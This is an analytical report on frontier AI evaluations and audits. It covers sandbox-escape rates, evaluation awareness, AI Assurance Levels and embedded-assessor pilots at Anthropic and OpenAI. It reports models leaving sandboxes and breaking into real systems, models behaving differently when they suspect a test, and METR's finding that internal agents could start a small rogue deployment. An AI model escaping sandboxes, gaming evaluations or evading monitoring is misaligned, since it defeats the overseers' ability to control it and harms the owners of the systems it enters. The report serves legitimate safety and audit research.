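The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too big to be chance. Even with 359 scenarios, the interval for Mythos 5 runs from 34% to 44%, so the rate in this test fell at least sixfold. But that sample is too small to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5, since telling 3.1% from 3.3% reliably would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

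The 3.1% rate at which Mythos 5.2 leaves its sandbox applies when the model meets an opening of the kind that the testers built in, not to real tasks in general. If one real task in 10,000 contains such an opening, and the model behaves as it did in the test, the rate is about three per million tasks. If one in 100 does, it is about 310 per million. The share of tasks with openings depends on how carefully customers set up their own systems, which a developer can't learn from a test. Openings do occur by accident, as they did in the misconfigured tests, which an outside partner had built.

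An agent that meets 22 such openings in a company's badly configured system has about an even chance of using at least one, if its choices are independent. All failures also count equally in the percentage, although reading a stray file is usually much less serious than using someone else's password.

### When the model suspects a test

All this assumes the model would have behaved the same way outside a test. Suspicion of being tested appears in Mythos 5.2's output more often than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

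The two published measurements of test recognition differ widely. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal values reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

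The figures are compatible because considering that something might be a test is a weaker condition than acting on that belief. A sensible person in a contrived situation might consider it every time. The 96% therefore probably overestimates how often recognition changed the outcome, and the 43% may be too low if the tools miss some cases.

A short calculation shows how much this matters for the sandbox figure. Let r be the share of scenarios that the model recognises, a its failure rate in those, and b its failure rate in the rest. Then

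3.1% = ra + (1 − r)b.

Real use is closer to the unrecognised scenarios, so an auditor wants to know b. The test alone shows only that b is between 0 and 3.1%/(1 − r). That upper limit is 5.4% if r is 43% and 78% if r is 96%. Both values of r come from other tests, so these figures illustrate the uncertainty rather than estimate b for the sandbox.

To explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5 by recognition alone, the new model would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests (39% × (1 − 0.92) ≈ 3.1%). This assumes that Mythos 5 recognised none of them, and that the new model never fails when it recognises a test and otherwise fails as often as Mythos 5 did. The recognition rate in the audit is too low to explain the whole improvement, but the institute's rate is high enough. Opus 5.5 had nearly the same failure rate in the sandbox with less recognition in the audit, which makes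 it more plausible that much of the improvement is real.

The accidents suggest that a model may also behave worse when it suspects a test. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the systems it broke into were real. A model that thinks nothing real is at stake may take risks it would otherwise avoid, in which case tests would *overstate* its failure rate in ordinary use. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. This criticism seems fair, because without the direction a reader can't tell whether 3.1% is too low or too high.

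To separate a from b, testers would have to compare matched scenarios that differ in how much they seem like tests. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not separate them.

Among the limitations of its August safety case, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken Claim 3, whose supports include the alignment assessment and experience with earlier models, since that experience also came partly from tests those models may have recognised. It would have less effect on claims about catching harm in progress, which depend more on monitoring.

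### Ratings instead of numbers

Anthropic's "low" rating is a category, not a numerical bound on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI also used a category when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In the system card, it treated the reasoning version as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI did so as a precaution, stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI was assessing the harm people might do with its model, while Anthropic was assessing the harm its model might do by itself.

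A category such as "low risk" can cover very different probabilities. Someone could reasonably use it for a 1% or a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per release. If developers made ten releases a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be almost 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

Nobody has the data to support a number, so any number a developer published would be a guess. This is the usual defence for not publishing one, but even a guess would let outsiders check whether the developer's judgements are consistent with each other and how much it changed its mind after an accident.

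Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. He thinks the decisions are mostly good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but writes that the assessments are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". In the biology trial, for example, no report produced with help from Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz asks what result would have crossed the threshold.

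Even a numerical threshold can leave room for judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI has doubled the pace of the company's own AI development. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in early November that the acceleration was about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Because METR's best estimate is just below the threshold and its upper estimate is well above it, the evidence cannot settle the matter, and the result depends on who bears the burden of proof.

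### What limited the evaluations

Developers publish little about what evaluations cost or how many people work on them. The best public figures on duration come from METR. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had the same access period and used five tasks. Ten business days is half the time that the EU's Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, although the access period may not include all the preparation and analysis. Both evaluations were unpaid and concerned research ability. The second explicitly did not assess alignment.

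METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Training can change a model a good deal in seven weeks, so someone at Anthropic had to judge that the findings still applied.

In the biology trial, sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and sixteen on one about rare earths, apparently with 16 hours each. If everyone used the full time, that is 512 hours of specialists' work, or 64 eight-hour days, before counting the graders. This is a serious effort, but a small one compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

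Running the model costs little. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. If a sandbox scenario involves reading 500,000 tokens and writing 50,000, it costs $6 at those prices. These are the bills for the sample sizes discussed above, without the cost of writing or grading the scenarios:

| Purpose | Scenarios | Cost at $6 each |
|---|---|---|
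| The smallest test that fits the published figures | 359 | about $2,200 |
| Telling 3.1% from 3.3% (per model) | 120,000 | $720,000 |
| Ruling out a rate of one in a million, if none fail | 3 million | $18 million |

A large developer could easily pay for the first two, and perhaps for the third, so cost does not explain why the public evidence about sandbox behaviour is so thin.

Time sometimes limits verification. Anthropic used a quicker method for its first search of the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the accidents soon, and that search missed one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were limited by access when they assessed the August safety case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the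 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR expects different terms in future. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, is even less direct, since it compares the transparency of documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without testing any model.

In other cases the evaluators had no adequate test. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 (the version released in June) 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. A version without the usual safety training scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy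 for current models and used simulated targets instead of people.

More money and time would help with both problems, because people could write harder tasks and recruit human subjects. They would help less with test recognition, because nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a model hasn't recognised a scenario as a test, even when the scenario is realistic.

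## Assurance levels for audits of frontier AI companies

Anyone who wants to rely on a developer's system card needs an independent check. No auditor can check everything, so auditors need an honest way to describe a partial check. Accountants and computer-security evaluators developed graded descriptions decades ago, and in January 2026 a group of AI researchers proposed similar grades for audits of frontier AI companies.

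### How accountants sign for a sample

Under international auditing standards, a full financial audit gives *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the auditor states that the accounts are free of material misstatement. A shorter review gives *limited assurance*. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that do not fit together, then states only that they found no reason to believe the accounts are materially wrong.

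A misstatement is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors turn this into a number before they start, often around 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with a profit of $100 million, that is $5 million. Suppose the company's books also show that customers owe it $300 million. The auditor can treat this as 300 million separate dollars, draw some at random and check the invoice behind each one. By the rule of three, n clean draws limit the overstated share to about 3/n, so keeping the possible overstatement below $5 million takes

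n = 3 × 300/5 = 180 draws.

In practice, auditors usually set a lower threshold for a single account and also count other evidence. Still, 180 draws can support an auditor's sign-off on a very large set of invoices because the errors and the threshold are both measured in dollars, whereas auditors of AI companies have no such common unit for harm.

### What buyers of security products choose

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels.

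| Grade | Official description | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Simple, low-risk products |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Network equipment and business software |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Network equipment and office machines |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Operating systems and firewalls |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Smart-card chips |
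| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Smart-card chips, a few specialised operating systems |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction |

Mathematical methods are required only at the two highest levels. EAL6 requires a formal model of the product's security policy, and EAL7 adds a formal specification and high-level design. Even EAL7 does not require a proof about the code itself, such as the one the developers of seL4 produced.

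Most buyers of general-purpose products have settled for EAL4 or lower, partly because of cost. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be "economically feasible to retrofit to an existing product line". A higher level may also win a vendor few extra customers, because since 2014 the member countries have generally accepted each other's certificates only up to EAL2, with exceptions for some agreed product types. Smart-card makers pay for higher levels because thieves can take the chip apart at leisure, and because one evaluation covers a design sold by the million. EAL7 has suited data diodes because they have few functions to verify.

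### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, 2026). AVERI has $7.5 million in funding, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

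*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper by more than 40 authors from AVERI and other organisations, proposes that auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of a well-controlled public product can miss an internal model with much wider permissions.

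They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with its reasoning and with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff |
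| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training data and logs; computing records; safety cases; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, looking for deliberate underperformance, confirming that the audited model is the deployed one |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including weights, and all training data; any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as the company makes them |
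| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers |

The next table sets out what each level can rule out.

| Level | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
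| AAL-2 | Negligence; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

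The levels mainly measure how far the auditor must take the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of its statements, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company may be cheating. Brundage and colleagues took that standard from arms control and think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

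Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. A company could count as leading if it had a system within three months of the best at any time in the past year. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

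These fees would not strain a large developer. California's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. For a company of that size, a $600,000 audit would cost 0.12% of revenue, and even $5 million a year would be only 1%. Staff time would add to this, but cost alone is a weak reason for a frontier developer to refuse an audit.

### Where proofs come in

None of the four levels requires a sound proof about a model's behaviour. At AAL-4, formal verification applies to the software that records which models the company trained and where it runs them. A proof about that software could show that nobody can alter a record unnoticed, but a harmful model with accurate records would still pass this check.

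Brundage and colleagues also hope to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A company might prove that a model with a particular digital fingerprint scored 92% on an agreed test. The auditor would then know the score for certain, although it would still come from a sample of inputs. The auditor could also confirm later that the company still runs the same model.

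### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not ready

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The main difficulty is making sure that the company has not left out anything important. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To find hidden training runs, auditors would need to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, and the techniques for that are immature.

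The records that would reassure an auditor are often the ones a company most wants to protect. Secure hardware can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the tests. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computation to be practical at scale.

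Auditors would also need to notice important changes as they happen. A data diode could send them a small, agreed stream of information about a data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such techniques. Companies can sooner adopt a simpler method, which is to give auditors desks and roughly the same access as employees. American regulators already work this way at nuclear plants and large banks.

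### Signing a claim about biological attacks

For example, testers cannot use real attacks to check the claim "this model does not give substantial help with a biological attack", so they give people harmless stand-in tasks and compare those who have the model with those who have only the internet. "Substantial" needs a numerical threshold, which serves the same purpose as materiality. The auditor and the company might agree on an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of people who finish the task.

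In the trial, 10% finish without the model and 12% finish with it. Each participant works for two days and costs $800.

| People in each group | 95% confidence interval for the increase | Does it rule out 10 points? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.7 to 10.7 points | No | $160,000 |
| 200 | −4.1 to 8.1 points | Yes | $320,000 |
| 1,900 | 0.0 to 4.0 points | Yes | $3 million |

The middle trial would use most or all of a typical AAL-1 budget, and the largest would cost three times as much as a $1 million AAL-2 audit. Cost can therefore limit the evidence for this claim. The choice of threshold matters just as much, since many people would call a doubling from 10% to 20% substantial.

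If the evidence turned out well, an auditor might sign the following statements.

| Level | Statement | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "In three weeks of tests through the API, we found no evidence of substantial help." | The company's account of its own trial |
| AAL-2 | "The company ran its trial as described. We repeated part of it without the safeguards, and the results support an increase below 10 points on these tasks." | That the unsampled tests and models are similar, and that the company is not deceiving the auditor |
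| AAL-3 | "This applies to every major model the company runs, including internal ones. We will withdraw the statement if a material change undermines it." | That the monitoring works |
| AAL-4 | "This holds even if the company has tried to deceive us." | That nobody has found a new way to evade the checks |

An auditor at any level would have to add the words "on these tasks" to the original claim before signing it. At AAL-4, an auditor can be almost certain that the company reported the trial honestly and tested the right model, but the stand-in tasks are no more like a real attack than at AAL-1. If each group had only 100 people, the trial also could not rule out an increase of 10 points, whatever the assurance level. A trial with novices also gives little evidence about how much the model would help a trained biologist.

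The model may also treat an auditor differently from an attacker. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an August experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the model thought was asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the person worked at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

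### Audits and pilots in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest exercise so far, a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

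In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee level" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. In November OpenAI signed up four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

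| Assessor and company | Time | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Rogue deployments by internal agents |
| METR at Anthropic | October | How much AI speeds up the company's own AI research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on site | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
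| METR at OpenAI | First phase agreed in November | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | First phase agreed in November | Model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's spring pilot went beyond AAL-1 in its access to internal models but lasted only a month. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project long enough for AAL-2, though it concerns one type of failure rather than the whole company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower assessment of whether the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. All of these are far from AAL-3, at which auditors may examine anything they choose.

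NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how any removal or refusal affects its conclusions.

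Removing evidence from an audit report can leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

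### A certificate is not a guarantee

People may read a certificate as a promise that nothing will go wrong. The public tends to think a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor promises much less. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap. Security certificates have the same problem. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-behaved users and only casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it offered little assurance to anyone who connected the system to the internet.

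Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level and assumptions. These details help people who read the report, but a buyer or a journalist may remember only the level. The level is also easy to misread, because it describes confidence in the findings rather than the quality of the company, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

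### Auditors who need their clients

In the spring pilot, METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. It also set a fairly high bar for disputing removals, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But METR needs good relations with them to do this work, and it acknowledges that this affected its decisions.

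Sharing an office may increase the pressure. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Yet he also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. It seems hard to give auditors that access without risking such friendships.

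Financial auditing rules treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit, and at least ten to stay within a 10% limit. There may not be that many developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest raising the limit or having auditors also work for other kinds of company, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They also want an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central organisation for accreditation and funding, because AI companies still choose their own assessors.

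A legal duty to undergo audits would at least prevent developers from quietly withdrawing from them. Illinois has enacted a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Too few auditors and too little time

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check that person's work. Such people are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor bring in specialists. They would also let recent employees of AI companies help with narrow technical questions, but not lead an audit. These measures would help, but auditors need time to gain experience, and if the law suddenly required audits, the shortage of experienced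 auditors could lead to box-ticking.

The same shortage makes it harder for auditors to keep up with new models. Anthropic released versions of Mythos in June, September and November 2026, so a four-month audit that began at the June release would have ended after the September one. Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major training run or release when it happens, and monitor the deployed system automatically. A certificate would lapse once one of its stated assumptions stopped being true.

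This works well for changes that auditors can recognise, such as a new model or a disabled filter. It is less convincing for gradual changes in ability or behaviour, since there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. Companies also want time to respond to findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants a chance to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay protects users from attackers who might exploit a flaw, but it also means the findings are older when they are published.
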